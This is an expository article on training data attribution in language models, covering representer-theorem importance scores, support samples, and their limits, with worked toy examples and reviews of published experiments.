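# Importance scores for training examples: which data shape a language model's predictions

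## What does it mean for a training example to support a prediction?

Training data attribution traces a model's behavior back to the data it learned from. It usually gives each training example an importance score, a number for how strongly the example supports or opposes something the model does. *TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) lists explaining predictions, finding poisoned or mislabeled data, and valuing data among the uses of attribution. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) adds crediting and paying the people who hold rights to the text. The idea behind attribution dates back at least to the 1970s, when statisticians measured how far one outlier could shift a regression line. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022) points out that this shift has no upper limit in ordinary least squares.

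### From a context to a probability

A language model takes a stretch of text, called the context, and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. In an example from Jurafsky and Martin's *Speech and Language Processing* (2026), the context is *So long and thanks for*, and the model gives *all* a probability of 0.44, *the* 0.33, *your* 0.15 and *that* 0.08. This example has only four tokens, but a real vocabulary is much larger. Li, Du and colleagues (2025), in *On Support Samples of Next Word Prediction*, trained a small GPT-2-style model with a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens.

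The probabilities come from a short calculation at the top of the network. The lower layers turn the context into a final hidden state, which is a vector, or ordered list of numbers (768 of them in Li and colleagues' model). During training, the model also learns an output vector of the same length for each token in the vocabulary. To get a token's logit, or raw score, the model multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the products. For example, using invented vectors of length two, if the final hidden state is (2, 1) and the output vector of *all* is (0.5, 0.2), the logit of *all* is 2 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.2 = 1.2. In the textbook's example, the other three logits are 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5.

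A function named softmax then turns logits into probabilities:

p(token | context) = exp(logit of the token) / sum of exp(logit) over the whole vocabulary

The probability of *all* is 3.32 divided by 7.49, or 0.44. The probabilities must add up to 1, so raising one token's logit always lowers the probabilities of the others. Many models also use the output vectors to represent tokens at the input, which the textbook's chapter *Transformers* calls weight tying.

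Training text supplies its own right answers. The six words *So long and thanks for all* hold five training examples, each a context with the token that actually followed it:

- *So* → *long*
- *So long* → *and*
- *So long and* → *thanks*
- *So long and thanks* → *for*
- *So long and thanks for* → *all*

At each position the model receives the true preceding text, regardless of what it predicted at the previous one. Treating each position as a separate example yields many examples even from a small corpus. Li and colleagues got 2.37 million from WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles.

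The loss on an example is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the true next token. For the example ending in *all*, the loss is about 0.8. It would be 0.1 if the model had given *all* a probability of 0.9, and 4.6 at a probability of 0.01. The gradient is the direction and rate at which the loss changes as each parameter in the network changes, and training consists of many small steps in the direction that lowers the loss. On the example ending in *all*, a step moves the output vector of *all* toward the final hidden state (2, 1) and moves the other three output vectors away from it. The step also adjusts the lower layers, which changes the final hidden state. Much of the disagreement over importance is about whether a score covers both the changes to the output vectors and the changes to the layers that compute the hidden states.

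### Three quantities with one name

Researchers use "importance" for at least three quantities, and an example can rank high on one and low on another.

A first possible measure of support is the weight an example has in the trained parameters. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2018) proved in *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks* that the last layer of a classifier is a weighted sum over the training examples, if training has converged and included a penalty on large weights. Li and colleagues extended the result to language models, where each token's output vector is a sum of the training examples' final hidden states, each multiplied by a coefficient. The coefficient is a target value (1 if the token is the example's true next token, 0 if not) minus the probability the trained model gives that token. If the four-token model above were fully trained, the example ending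 in *all* would have a coefficient of 0.56 in the output vector of *all* and −0.33 in that of *the*. The coefficients depend on the output token but not on the query (the context and token whose probability is being explained), so they stay the same whatever text the model later receives.

A weight like this is useful when there is no particular prediction to explain. Yeh and colleagues flipped 40 percent of the labels in a set of pictures of cars and horses, then ranked the pictures by the size of their weights to decide which labels a person should check first. Checking labels in that order found as many wrong ones as using influence functions did, and correcting them gave the best test accuracy of the methods they compared. However, the classifier was a logistic regression, which is only an output layer, whereas a language model has many learned layers beneath its output layer.

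An example's contribution to a prediction, unlike its weight, depends on the query. Up to a constant factor, the contribution is the weight times the similarity between the example's final hidden state and the query's, and the contributions of all training examples add up to the query's logit. Suppose the query is *Many thanks for* → *all*, with a final hidden state of (1.5, 1). Its dot product with the example's hidden state, (2, 1), gives a similarity of 4, so the example ending in *all* contributes 0.56 × 4 = 2.24 before rescaling. For a context about square roots with a final hidden state of (−1, 2), the similarity is 0, so the same example contributes nothing. Yeh and colleagues note that a contribution is large only when the weight is large and the similarity is high.

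The leave-one-out effect is the change in a prediction when one removes an example and trains the model again on everything else. Hammoudeh and Lowd write it as a difference of losses:

leave-one-out effect = loss on the query after training without the example − loss on the query after training with it

A positive value means the example helped, since the loss is higher without it. This quantity also depends on the query, unlike Cook's distance, a related measure that compares the two models' parameters rather than their predictions.

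It is easy to slide from contribution to leave-one-out effect, and I think most casual readings of importance scores do.

An example's contribution is its share of an existing model's logit, while its leave-one-out effect depends on a second model, which usually nobody has trained. Suppose the corpus contains *So long and thanks for all* twice. Both copies contribute to the logit, but deleting one may change very little because the new model can learn the same thing from the other. Conversely, an example that the trained model predicts with near certainty has a coefficient close to 0, so it contributes almost nothing at the output layer, but it may have helped form the hidden states that other predictions depend on. Only retraining, or an estimate that covers the lower layers, could reveal that effect.

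Removing a document is only one way a developer might change the data. In *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) distinguish it from giving a document slightly more or less weight and from replacing the whole mixture of sources, and warn that an estimate of the effect of one change does not apply to another. A large past effect also doesn't mean a document is worth showing to the model again, since the model may already have learned what it can from it.

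### The general definition, and how to read a score

Park and colleagues give a definition broad enough for all of this. They first fix a model output function, which is any number computed from the trained model and the query, such as the loss or a logit. A data attribution method is then a function τ that takes a query z and a training set S of n examples and returns n real numbers, one for each example's importance to that output:

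τ(z, S) = (score of example 1, ..., score of example n)

The definition doesn't specify how a method computes the scores. A list of coefficients for one token fits the definition if it is treated as a function that returns the same list for every context. BM25, a keyword-search formula that Sindlinger and colleagues use as a baseline, also fits, even though it ignores the model. Park and colleagues observe that nearly all methods are additive, meaning that the score of a group is the sum of its members' scores. Such a sum may underestimate the importance of the two copies of *So long and thanks for all*, because deleting both could have a far larger effect than the two single deletions suggest. Hammoudeh and Lowd report that related examples often have a joint effect larger than the sum of their separate effects.

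*A Survey of Data Attribution* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) explains the usual reading, in which the size of a score gives the strength of the influence and the sign gives its direction. Examples with positive scores are called proponents or excitatory examples, and those with negative scores are called opponents or inhibitory examples. Suppose the corpus also contains *A note of thanks for the*, and the context before *the* also has the final hidden state (2, 1). This example's coefficient in the output vector of *all* is −0.44, and it contributes −1.76 to the query *Many thanks for* → *all*. Nothing is wrong with the example, but its contribution is negative because it supports *the*, which competes with *all*.

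Negative scores can be more informative than positive ones. Yeh and colleagues examined why an image classifier had labeled an antelope as a deer. They found that the strongest opponents included many training pictures that showed an antelope next to another animal and were labeled as the other animal. Papers differ in their sign conventions. The 2017 paper by Koh and Liang that brought influence functions into deep learning reports the effect of giving an example more weight, so its scores have the opposite sign from those in the formula that Sindlinger and colleagues use.

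Studies also differ in what they score. Li and colleagues score single tokens in context, while Sindlinger and colleagues score sentences. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) also scores sentences and draws on about 2.4 million of them from Wikipedia. Schoenegger and Roth score documents in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026). Opposing effects cancel more easily within larger units.

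Matlin and colleagues describe an experiment by Coalson and colleagues in which the choice of unit mattered. The experiment aimed to reduce toxic output from a model with 160 million parameters. Removing the highest-scoring 10 percent of documents reduced toxicity by at most 10 percent. Removing half of the documents reduced it by 33 percent but clearly weakened the model's general command of language. The document scores did not separate toxic passages from shared function words and odd tokens in harmless text. When the researchers identified small clusters of tokens and penalized those during training, toxicity fell by a factor of four to ten. They also changed the scoring and the intervention, so the improvement cannot all be attributed to the finer unit.

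Searching the corpus for text similar to a model's output does not establish which training examples influenced that output. *OLMoTrace* (2025) finds word-for-word matches in trillions of training tokens within seconds, but a matching passage may not have changed the model. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), such matches also do not explain how the model combined its sources to produce translations, poems or reasoning. The choice of method matters in practice, because Schoenegger and Roth compared twelve methods on seven models and found low agreement between rankings based on gradients, the model's internal states, separate text-embedding models and shared words. Circuit tracing follows a prediction through the neurons of the finished network, but does not identify which training examples shaped those neurons.

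### Why nobody retrains once per example

Computing leave-one-out effects for a whole training set of n examples takes n + 1 trainings, one on all the data and one for each example left out. For Li and colleagues' 2.37 million examples, this would take about 270 years of computing if each training took an hour, and their model is tiny by present standards.

Randomness in training also makes the leave-one-out effect hard to measure. Two trainings on identical data start from different random parameters and take the examples in a different order, so they produce somewhat different models. This variation can easily hide the effect of leaving out one example. Averaging over many trainings reduces the error, but halving it takes four times as many models for each example. Sindlinger and colleagues cite this sensitivity to randomness as one reason to doubt whether the leave-one-out effect is the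 right quantity to estimate.

Some methods train fewer models by using the same set to score every example. Feldman and Zhang train each model on a random 70 percent of the data. For each example, they then compare the average loss of the models trained on it with that of the models trained without it. According to Park and colleagues, these methods still need thousands or tens of thousands of trainings to work well, which rules them out for large models.

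The remaining option is to estimate an example's support for a prediction from a model that is already trained. Influence functions use gradients and curvature to approximate how a prediction would shift if one example counted slightly less in training. Coefficients and contributions take even less computation, because they require only the final hidden states and probabilities that the trained model computes anyway.

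## How is a score read off the model's output layer?

The rule that an output vector is a sum of final hidden states, each multiplied by a coefficient, is a representer theorem, and its proof requires only a little calculus.

### The proof

Suppose a model trains on N examples. Write x_i for the context of example i, y_i for its true next token, h_i for its final hidden state, and θ_v for the output vector of a token v. Training minimizes the average loss plus a penalty on large parameters:

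objective = −(1/N) Σ log p(y_i | x_i) + λ × (sum of the squares of the parameters)

The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. Now change θ_v slightly and keep every other parameter fixed.

1. The log-probability of the true token is its logit minus the logarithm of the softmax denominator. The logit responds only if v is the true token, and then at the rate h_i. The logarithm of the denominator responds for every v, at the rate p(v | x_i) h_i. The log-probability therefore changes at the rate c_i h_i, where c_i = 1 − p(v | x_i) if v is the true token and −p(v | x_i) if it is not. This c_i is the coefficient of example i for token v.
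2. The penalty changes at the rate 2λθ_v.
3. At a point where the gradient is zero, the two rates balance: (1/N) Σ c_i h_i = 2λθ_v.
4. Dividing by 2λ gives the theorem:

θ_v = (1 / 2Nλ) Σ c_i h_i

Multiplying both sides by a query's final hidden state h splits the logit of v into contributions:

logit of v = Σ c_i (h_i · h) / (2Nλ)

The theorem describes a balance of forces on θ_v. Each example pushes θ_v along its own hidden state, with a force equal to the model's remaining error on that example, and the penalty pulls θ_v back toward zero. Without the penalty, λ would be zero and the formula would divide by zero. The factor 1/(2Nλ) is the same for every example, so it doesn't affect the ranking within one model. The value of λ during training still matters because it changes the probabilities, which determine the coefficients.

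The probabilities for a context add up to 1, so an example's coefficients across the whole vocabulary add up to 0. The example adds to the output vector of its true token and subtracts the same total amount from the others. In a model that satisfies the theorem, all the output vectors must therefore sum to zero, which takes little compute to check. If they clearly do not, the model does not satisfy the theorem, but a sum of zero does not prove that it does.

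### From support vectors to next words

Li and colleagues credit the theorem to a 2001 paper by Crammer and Singer on multiclass support vector machines, and to Yeh and colleagues. A support vector machine is a classifier whose boundary depends on only some of the training examples. The rest have a coefficient of exactly zero, so deleting them would not move the boundary. Softmax never produces a probability of exactly 0 or 1, so in a language model every example keeps some weight in every output vector. Li and colleagues therefore need a threshold, and they call an example a support sample for a token if its coefficient is at least 0.9 in absolute value.

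Older representer theorems covered models that are linear in a fixed set of features, and they described the best possible solution, which nobody can guarantee finding for a deep network. Yeh and colleagues saw that neither condition is necessary for the output layer. Their proof differentiates only with respect to the output vectors, so the layers below can have any form, and it works at any point where the gradient is zero. They penalize only the last layer, whereas Li and colleagues penalize all parameters, but the formula for θ_v is the same.

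Whether an example is excitatory or inhibitory for a query depends on the similarity as well as the coefficient, since two hidden states that point in opposite directions have a negative dot product. Li and colleagues assume that the dot products between final hidden states are never negative. Under this assumption, an example supports its own next token and opposes all others, whatever the query. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2021) omits the minus sign from the derivative, so implementing the formula as printed there would turn every excitatory example into an inhibitory one.

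### Four examples worked by hand

In a simple case, the vocabulary has two tokens, A and B, and there are four training examples with fixed hidden states. Three examples have the hidden state (1, 0), and their next tokens are A, A and B. The fourth has the hidden state (0, 1) and the next token B. λ is 0.1233, so 1/(2Nλ) is 1.014.

In the context (1, 0), the data favor A by two to one. The model would give A a probability of 0.667 without a penalty, and the penalty lowers this to 0.6. The coefficients for A are +0.4, +0.4 and −0.6, which add up to 0.2. Multiplying by 1.014 gives 0.203 as the first entry of A's output vector. By symmetry, B's first entry is −0.203. The two logits differ by 0.405, which softmax turns into a probability of 0.6 for A, matching the value used to compute the coefficients. The same reasoning gives A a probability of about 0.336 in the context (0, 1), so the fourth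 example's coefficient for A is −0.336.

Now suppose the query is the context (1, 0), and we remove one example at a time in two ways. The first subtracts the example's term from both output vectors and changes nothing else. The second retrains the output vectors without the example, while each remaining example keeps its weight of 1/4 in the average.

| Example | Coefficient for A | Contribution to A's logit | Probability of A after subtracting it | Probability of A after retraining without it |
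|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) → A, first copy | +0.4 | +0.405 | 0.400 | 0.500 |
| (1, 0) → A, second copy | +0.4 | +0.405 | 0.400 | 0.500 |
| (1, 0) → B | −0.6 | −0.608 | 0.835 | 0.741 |
| (0, 1) → B | −0.336 | 0 | 0.600 | 0.600 |

Subtraction gets the direction of the change right each time but overstates its size. Retraining without the third example makes A easier to predict, so the two remaining A examples have less error. Their coefficients fall from 0.4 to 0.259, and A's logit rises by 0.322, about half of the 0.608 obtained by subtraction. When one of the A examples is removed, subtraction makes B the more likely token, but retraining leaves A and B tied.

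The result also depends on how the remaining examples are weighted. If each of the three counts for 1/3 of the average, as it would in an ordinary new training run, the penalty is relatively weaker, and removing the third example raises the probability of A to 0.773.

Li and colleagues apply the subtraction to their GPT-2-style model. They remove small sets of support samples from every output vector and measure the loss again without retraining. The toy example suggests that the direction of such results is more reliable than their size. It also leaves out part of the problem, because its hidden states stay fixed, while retraining a real model without an example would change them too.

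### Many sets of weights give the same output vector

In the toy example, any three coefficients that add up to 0.2 produce the same first entry in A's output vector. Both (+0.4, +0.4, −0.6) and (0.2, 0, 0) work, though the second list gives all the credit to one example. Real models constrain the coefficients even less. An output vector in Li and colleagues' model has 768 entries, so there are 768 equations for 2.37 million unknown coefficients.

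Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2023) prove in *Sample based Explanations via Generalized Representers* the general result that adding a list of numbers to the coefficients leaves the model's outputs unchanged for every query if the hidden states weighted by those numbers sum to zero. They choose the coefficients given by the derivative of the loss because these measure how sensitive the loss on each example is to the model's output there. This reason is sensible, but other coefficients also give contributions that add up to the logit, so that property cannot show that this division of credit is the right one.

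In the same paper, Tsai and colleagues give a different kind of argument for multiplying a weight by a similarity, based on properties that one might want from any importance score. Two of these are that an example with no effect on its own prediction should have no effect on any other, and that if one example has no effect on another, the second should have no effect on the first. Any score that meets these and three more technical conditions must be the product of a weight that does not depend on the query and a similarity that does. The proof does not determine which similarity to use. Influence functions also fit the form, with a similarity built from gradients and curvature instead of final hidden states.

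### Where real models depart from the theorem

The most obvious problem is the requirement that the gradient be zero. Hammoudeh and Lowd observe that the last layer has seldom reached such a point when training ends. Li and colleagues keep the checkpoint with the lowest loss on validation text, regardless of the gradient.

How much this matters depends on λ. If a gradient G remains, step 3 of the proof has G left over, and the output vector becomes

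θ_v = (1 / 2Nλ) Σ c_i h_i + G / (2λ)

With λ at 0.001, a leftover gradient of 0.001 in one entry shifts that entry by 0.5. The extreme case is the toy model before training, when both output vectors are zero and both tokens have a probability of 0.5. The coefficients for A in the context (1, 0) are then +0.5, +0.5 and −0.5, and the formula gives contributions that total 0.507, although the actual logit is 0.

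A second departure comes from the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into parameter updates. Programmers usually set a "weight decay" value instead of including the penalty in the objective. The two are equivalent under plain gradient descent, but not under AdamW, a common optimizer for language models. AdamW divides each parameter's gradient by its recent typical size, then shrinks the parameter in a separate step without that division. Once training has settled, each entry of an output vector is still roughly a sum over examples, but every entry has its own scaling factor, so the correct similarity would be a dot product that counts some entries more than others. Li and colleagues treat the weight-decay setting as the strength of a squared penalty, which is exact only for plain gradient descent.

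Weight tying causes a third problem. If a token's output vector also represents that token at the input, its gradient has an extra term from every example whose context contains the token. The balance in step 3 then includes terms unrelated to predicting the token, so the sum of coefficients times hidden states no longer equals the output vector. OpenAI's original GPT-2 ties the input and output vectors. Li and colleagues use the GPT-2 architecture but write the output vectors as separate parameters, so whether the theorem applies to their trained model depends on the weight-tying setting in their code.

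Two other assumptions, the squared penalty and the training loss, are easier to change. *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Regularized High-dimensional Models* extends the theorem to other penalties. According to Hammoudeh and Lowd, these include the sum of absolute values, which sets many parameters to exactly zero. In the extended theorem, the weight keeps its form but the similarity changes. Li and colleagues point out that a model trained with a different loss could have a different formula for its output vectors and different important examples.

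These departures don't change the coefficient's value, and ranking examples by coefficient requires neither λ nor a zero gradient. But the coefficient can no longer be interpreted as the example's weight in the output vector, so the claim that the contributions add up to the logit also fails.

### Refitting the last layer

Yeh and colleagues deal with the unmet conditions by training the last layer a little longer. They freeze the layers below, add the squared penalty, and run a precise optimizer until the gradient of the last layer is almost zero. With the hidden states fixed, this is a convex problem, so the optimizer cannot get stuck in a poor local solution. For a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten categories, refitting took about 7 seconds. Scoring all the training images for one query then took a tenth of a second, compared with over four minutes for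 influence functions.

The remedy has two versions, and the difference matters for language models. The first refits the last layer to the true labels. The second is for a model that has already been trained, perhaps without a penalty. It fits the new last layer to the old model's probabilities, so the predictions change as little as possible. Madsen and colleagues remark that the theorem on its own could count as a method for models explainable by design, since it requires a penalized last layer. The second version makes the theorem usable on other models.

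The second version, however, replaces the true label in the coefficient with the old model's probability, so the coefficient becomes the old model's probability minus the new model's. With the same λ, this refit lowers the toy model's probability of A in the context (1, 0) from 0.6 to 0.56. All three examples with that context then get a coefficient of +0.04 for A, including the one whose next token was B, because the calculation no longer uses the true next tokens. This does little harm in an image classifier that gives nearly every training image its correct label with near certainty. In text, the same context can continue in many ways, and a score that doesn't depend on which continuation occurred is no longer a score for a training example in the sense used here. Refitting to the true next tokens avoids the problem but changes the model's predictions more.

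To show that refitting works, Yeh and colleagues applied the second version to VGG-16, an image network, with λ at 0.001. They rebuilt the network's probabilities from the contributions, and the correlation with the actual probabilities was almost 1 on both training and test images. However, most of the points lay near 0 or 1, where a high correlation is easy to get. A language model would be a harder test because it spreads its probability over thousands of tokens. Even a perfect correlation would confirm only that the contributions add up to the right total, and many other divisions of credit have the same total.

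### The same examples for every query

*Representer Point Selection via Local Jacobian Expansion for Post-hoc Classifier Explanation* (Sui, Wu and Sanner, 2021) raises two objections to the refitted scores. One is that the scores depend on λ, which the person doing the explaining has to choose. For one test photograph, the top three training images changed as λ went from 0.00001 to 0.1. This makes it hard to tell whether the list describes the original model or the refitted one.

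Their other, more damaging objection is that different inputs can receive the same top-ranked training examples. Four different test photographs that the model placed in the same class had the same top three training images, in the same order. Two unrelated positive film reviews also had an identical top three. Such a list may describe the class, but it does not explain why the model classified a particular photograph or review as it did.

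This happens because the score multiplies an example's similarity to the query by its coefficient, which is large when the model predicts the example badly. Either factor can make the contribution large. An example with a coefficient of 0.9 and a similarity of 2 contributes 1.8 before rescaling, while one with a coefficient of 0.01 and a similarity of 10 contributes only 0.1, although it is far closer to the query. Queries in the same class also tend to have similar hidden states, so switching between them barely changes the ranking. Hammoudeh and Lowd describe this as a general weakness of gradient-based scores. Gradient sizes can vary by several orders of magnitude across a training set, which makes badly predicted or abnormal examples look important for every query.

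In a language model, the next token plays the role of the class. Two queries about the same token use the same coefficients, so their rankings can differ only through the similarities. The objection is weaker when the coefficients are used alone, because a list of the examples with the most weight in an output vector is not supposed to depend on the query. It still applies when such a list is presented as the explanation of a particular prediction.

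Sui and colleagues reply with a different way of dividing up the last layer, which they call a local Jacobian expansion. It works as follows:

1. Start from the trained last layer, and assume that its gradient is close to zero.
2. Take one small step that raises the loss, to reach a nearby set of parameters.
3. Use the gradient and the curvature at the nearby point to calculate the step back. It equals minus the inverse of the curvature matrix times the average gradient.
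4. The average gradient is a sum over examples, so the step back splits into one share per example. Divide the nearby parameters themselves equally among the N examples.
5. Multiply each example's total by the query's hidden state to get its contribution.

This method needs no penalty and no refitting, so the scores describe the original model. The curvature also makes a few badly predicted examples less dominant. In Sui and colleagues' tests, photographs of the same class now had different top images, and the top three stayed the same when the size of the small step varied twentyfold. They also flipped 20 to 30 percent of the training labels and used the scores to decide which labels to check first. On photographs, checking 40 percent of the data this way found about 60 more wrong labels than using the refitted model's scores, an advantage of 3 percent. On film reviews, the advantage was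 about 1 percent.

These gains are modest, and the variety of the lists is a stronger argument for the method. For a positive review that opened with "This movie", the top three training reviews all began with "This". Sui and colleagues take the match as a clue to what the model had learned, but they did not test whether the opening word affected the prediction.

The reply also loses some of the original theorem's appeal. Step 4 gives every example an equal share, so only the curvature term can rank the examples. That term closely resembles an influence function for the last layer, as Sui and colleagues acknowledge, and the two methods selected many of the same photographs. The curvature matrix also generally mixes the entries of a hidden state, so a share does not separate cleanly into a coefficient and a plain similarity. The matrix is also enormous for a language model. The output layer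 of Li and colleagues' small model has 38.6 million parameters, so its full curvature matrix would have about 1.5 quadrillion entries.

The method still requires a gradient of approximately zero, although Hammoudeh and Lowd credit it with removing that requirement. Its derivation begins by setting the gradient to approximately zero, and Sui and colleagues themselves name early stopping as an exception.

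Hammoudeh and Lowd describe a simpler response, rescaling every gradient to length 1 before comparing them. At the output layer, the score then depends only on the sign of the coefficient and the angle between the two hidden states. Badly predicted examples no longer score higher because of their larger gradients, but the contributions no longer add up to the logit. Rescaling also discards information, because large gradients do have large effects during training.

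Another option is to sum an example's coefficients over all of training. An example the model learned early has a coefficient near zero at the end, even if it did much to shape the output vectors at the start. Tsai and colleagues compared the two approaches on small two-class networks, using the final hidden states to measure similarity in both cases. They removed up to 10 percent of the training examples, starting with those that had the most negative scores for a query, and measured how much the network's output for that query rose. The average rise was 2.51 with coefficients from the refitted layer and 3.44 with summed coefficients for handwritten digits, 1.65 and 2.26 for photographs, 0.37 and 1.34 for toxic comments, and 0.86 and 2.14 for news articles. Random removal never produced a rise above 0.19. The summed version needs coefficients recorded during training, so it can't be used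 on a finished model that lacks such a record.

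## Which training examples get high scores, and what do they contribute?

Li and colleagues trained their 117-million-parameter model on WikiText-2, then computed the coefficients of all the training examples. An example counts as a support sample of the whole model if it reaches the 0.9 threshold for at least one token in the vocabulary.

### A support sample is a badly predicted example

Under this definition, an example is a support sample exactly when the model gives its true next token a probability of at most 0.1, so each example needs one check instead of 50,257. This is equivalent to a loss of at least 2.3 nats (the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural). The coefficient for the true next token reaches 0.9 when the model gives that token a probability of 0.1 or less. The coefficient for a wrong token reaches −0.9 only when the model gives that token at least 0.9, which leaves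 at most 0.1 for the true one. The argument works for any threshold t, with 1 − t in place of 0.1.

Support samples are exactly the hard-to-predict samples, although Li and colleagues describe them as "roughly hard-to-predict samples". An untrained model spreads its probability almost evenly over the vocabulary, so every example starts out as a support sample. An example stops being one when the model learns to predict it.

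The threshold of 0.9 is somewhat arbitrary. Li and colleagues justify it with a jump in the distribution, from 9.27 percent of examples scoring between 0.8 and 0.9 to 54.16 percent scoring above 0.9. But the range from 0.8 to 0.9 covers only losses between 1.6 and 2.3, while the top range covers every loss above that. They also point to the steep fall in the number of support samples between thresholds of 0.9 and 1.0, but the number has to reach zero at 1.0 because softmax keeps every coefficient below 1. A threshold of 0.8 would raise the share of support samples to about 63 percent.

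### Which examples qualify

1.29 million examples, or 54 percent of the training set, qualify at a threshold of 0.9. Their average loss is 5.30, compared with 3.28 for the whole training set, so they account for about 88 percent of the total training loss. The average loss of the remaining examples is about 0.9.

Li and colleagues read the high share as a sign that the model discovered few patterns and needed more than a small number of representative examples. That is probably part of the reason, since the model and the corpus are both small, but text is also inherently unpredictable. If twenty words could follow a context equally well, a perfect model would give each a probability of 0.05, and every example with that context would be a support sample. *Rho-1* (2024) indicates how common this may be. It continued training a model with about a billion parameters on 15 billion tokens of mathematical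 web text and tracked the loss on some 320,000 held-out tokens. The loss stayed high throughout for 11 percent of them, and the paper suggests inherent uncertainty as the likely reason. A coefficient cannot distinguish an example that no model could predict from one that this model has not yet learned.

Whether an example is a support sample depends heavily on the type of word that comes next. When Li and colleagues tagged each example by the part of speech of its next token, 86 percent of verbs were support samples but only 20 percent of punctuation marks. Nouns, adjectives, adverbs and numbers were also above the overall rate of 54 percent, while determiners, prepositions and auxiliary verbs were below it. Li and colleagues conclude that the output layer keeps more information about verbs than about punctuation. A simpler explanation is that writers have many verbs to choose from but few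 punctuation marks, so the model seldom gives the correct verb a probability above 0.1.

The tokens with the most support samples are nevertheless short grammatical words: *and* has 18,657, *in* has 16,690 and *a* has 15,309. These words are so frequent that even a modest share of their occurrences is a large number. At the other end of the list, 58 percent of tokens have fewer than ten support samples, and Li and colleagues infer that the model has a clear pattern for predicting most tokens. Some of these low counts may instead reflect rarity, since a token that occurs five times in the corpus cannot be the true next token of more than five support samples, however badly the model predicts it. Dividing each token's count by its number of occurrences would show how many of the 58 percent are well predicted and how many are merely rare.

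An example from Li and colleagues shows the effect of repetition. The token *etts* ends the names *Burnetts*, *Corbetts* and *Plunketts*. *Burnetts* and *Corbetts* each occur once in the training data, and both are support samples for *etts*. *Plunketts* occurs 68 times, and the example they show from it is not a support sample.

### Weak predictions and confident mistakes

Support samples for a given token come in two types. Excitatory samples have that token as their true next token, but the model assigns it too little probability. Inhibitory samples have a different next token, but the model assigns the given token a probability of at least 0.9. Li and colleagues call these Type-1 and Type-2, respectively.

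The same example can be excitatory for one token and inhibitory for another. Suppose the true next token is *for*, and the model gives *of* a probability of 0.93, *for* 0.04 and all other tokens a combined 0.03. The example's coefficient is −0.93 for *of* and +0.96 for *for*, so it is inhibitory for *of* and excitatory for *for*. Every inhibitory example is also excitatory for the true token, because a wrong token with a probability of 0.9 or more leaves at most 0.1 for the true one. But an excitatory example isn't always inhibitory for another token. For example, the model might give *for* 0.04 and spread the rest thinly over hundreds of tokens.

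Selecting all high-loss examples by perplexity (the exponential of the average loss) already includes every inhibitory example, because each has a loss of at least 2.3. Li and colleagues think that perplexity-based methods capture only excitatory examples, and they present the importance of inhibitory ones as new. The role of inhibitory examples in the output vectors may be new, though.

A score from image classification separates confident mistakes from weak predictions. *Deep Learning on a Data Diet* (Paul, Ganguli and Dziugaite, 2021) scores an example by the length of its error vector, which has one entry per class, and averages that length over several trainings. The entries are the coefficients with their signs reversed. The confident mistake about *of* has a length of 1.34 and the thinly spread prediction has a length of just under 1, although both have the same loss. Mislabeled pictures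 are typical confident mistakes, and leaving out a small group of images with the very highest scores improved accuracy, more so when some labels were wrong.

Confident mistakes involve only about 3 percent of the vocabulary in Li and colleagues' model. They linked each true token to the token that the model had confidently predicted in its place, and the resulting network contained 1,690 tokens. The equals sign had the most incoming links, from 242 different tokens. WikiText puts equals signs around headings, so many of these mistakes may come from headings that continued where the model predicted they would end.

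### Subtracting support samples from the output vectors

Li and colleagues ran their subtraction test, which involves no retraining, on two tokens, *hens* and *ction*, to see what each type of support sample does. Each token has five excitatory and five inhibitory support samples. The losses are on the training set.

| Examples subtracted | *hens*: loss on all examples | *hens*: loss where *hens* comes next | *ction*: loss on all examples | *ction*: loss where *ction* comes next |
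|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.28 | 0.24 | 3.28 | 0.56 |
| All ten support samples | 4.45 | 2.37 | 3.52 | 1.50 |
| Excitatory only | 3.35 | 16.73 | 3.28 | 33.09 |
| Inhibitory only | 4.75 | 0.00 | 3.90 | 0.00 |
| Same number at random | 3.75 | 0.27 | 3.80 | 0.51 |

Without the excitatory examples, the model gives *hens* a probability of about one in 18 million where it is the correct token. Without the inhibitory examples, the model predicts *hens* perfectly in those places, but the loss on all examples rises from 3.28 to 4.75 because *hens* takes probability from the correct tokens elsewhere.

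The directions of the changes in loss follow from the algebra if the similarities between hidden states are never negative, so the test mostly supports that assumption. The losses of 16.73 and 33.09 cannot be estimates of what removing the examples from the corpus would do. Subtracting at most ten random examples, out of 2.37 million, raised the average loss by about half a nat, but training a new model without them would surely leave the average almost unchanged. The test also covers only two tokens, both with very few support samples, and the results could be different for a word like *and*.

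### Retraining on part of the data

Li and colleagues' retraining experiments come closer to measuring the effect of actually removing examples. They reduced the training set in three ways. The first kept only the support samples. The second sampled examples with a probability based on the coefficient, which favored high scorers but kept some low scorers. The third removed examples at random, as many as there are low scorers. On each reduced set, they either retrained only the output vectors, using the original model's hidden states, or trained the whole model.

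| What they retrained | Training data | Test loss | Support samples in the data used (millions), original model → retrained model | Support samples among all 2.37 million examples after retraining (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output vectors | All examples | 5.08 | 1.29 | 1.29 |
| Output vectors | Support samples only | 5.64 | 1.29 → 1.18 | 1.90 |
| Output vectors | Weighted sample | 5.13 | 0.87 → 0.87 | 1.33 |
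| Output vectors | Random sample | 5.18 | 0.70 → 0.74 | 1.38 |
| Whole model | All examples | 5.08 | 1.29 | 1.29 |
| Whole model | Support samples only | 6.57 | 1.29 → 1.28 | 2.36 |
| Whole model | Weighted sample | 5.69 | 0.87 → 1.01 | 1.76 |
| Whole model | Random sample | 5.47 | 0.70 → 0.73 | 1.45 |

When the hidden states are fixed and only the output vectors are trained, removing 40 to 50 percent of the data reduces performance only slightly, and weighted sampling does slightly better than random removal. When the whole model is retrained, random removal does better than weighted sampling. Training on support samples alone gives the worst result in both cases.

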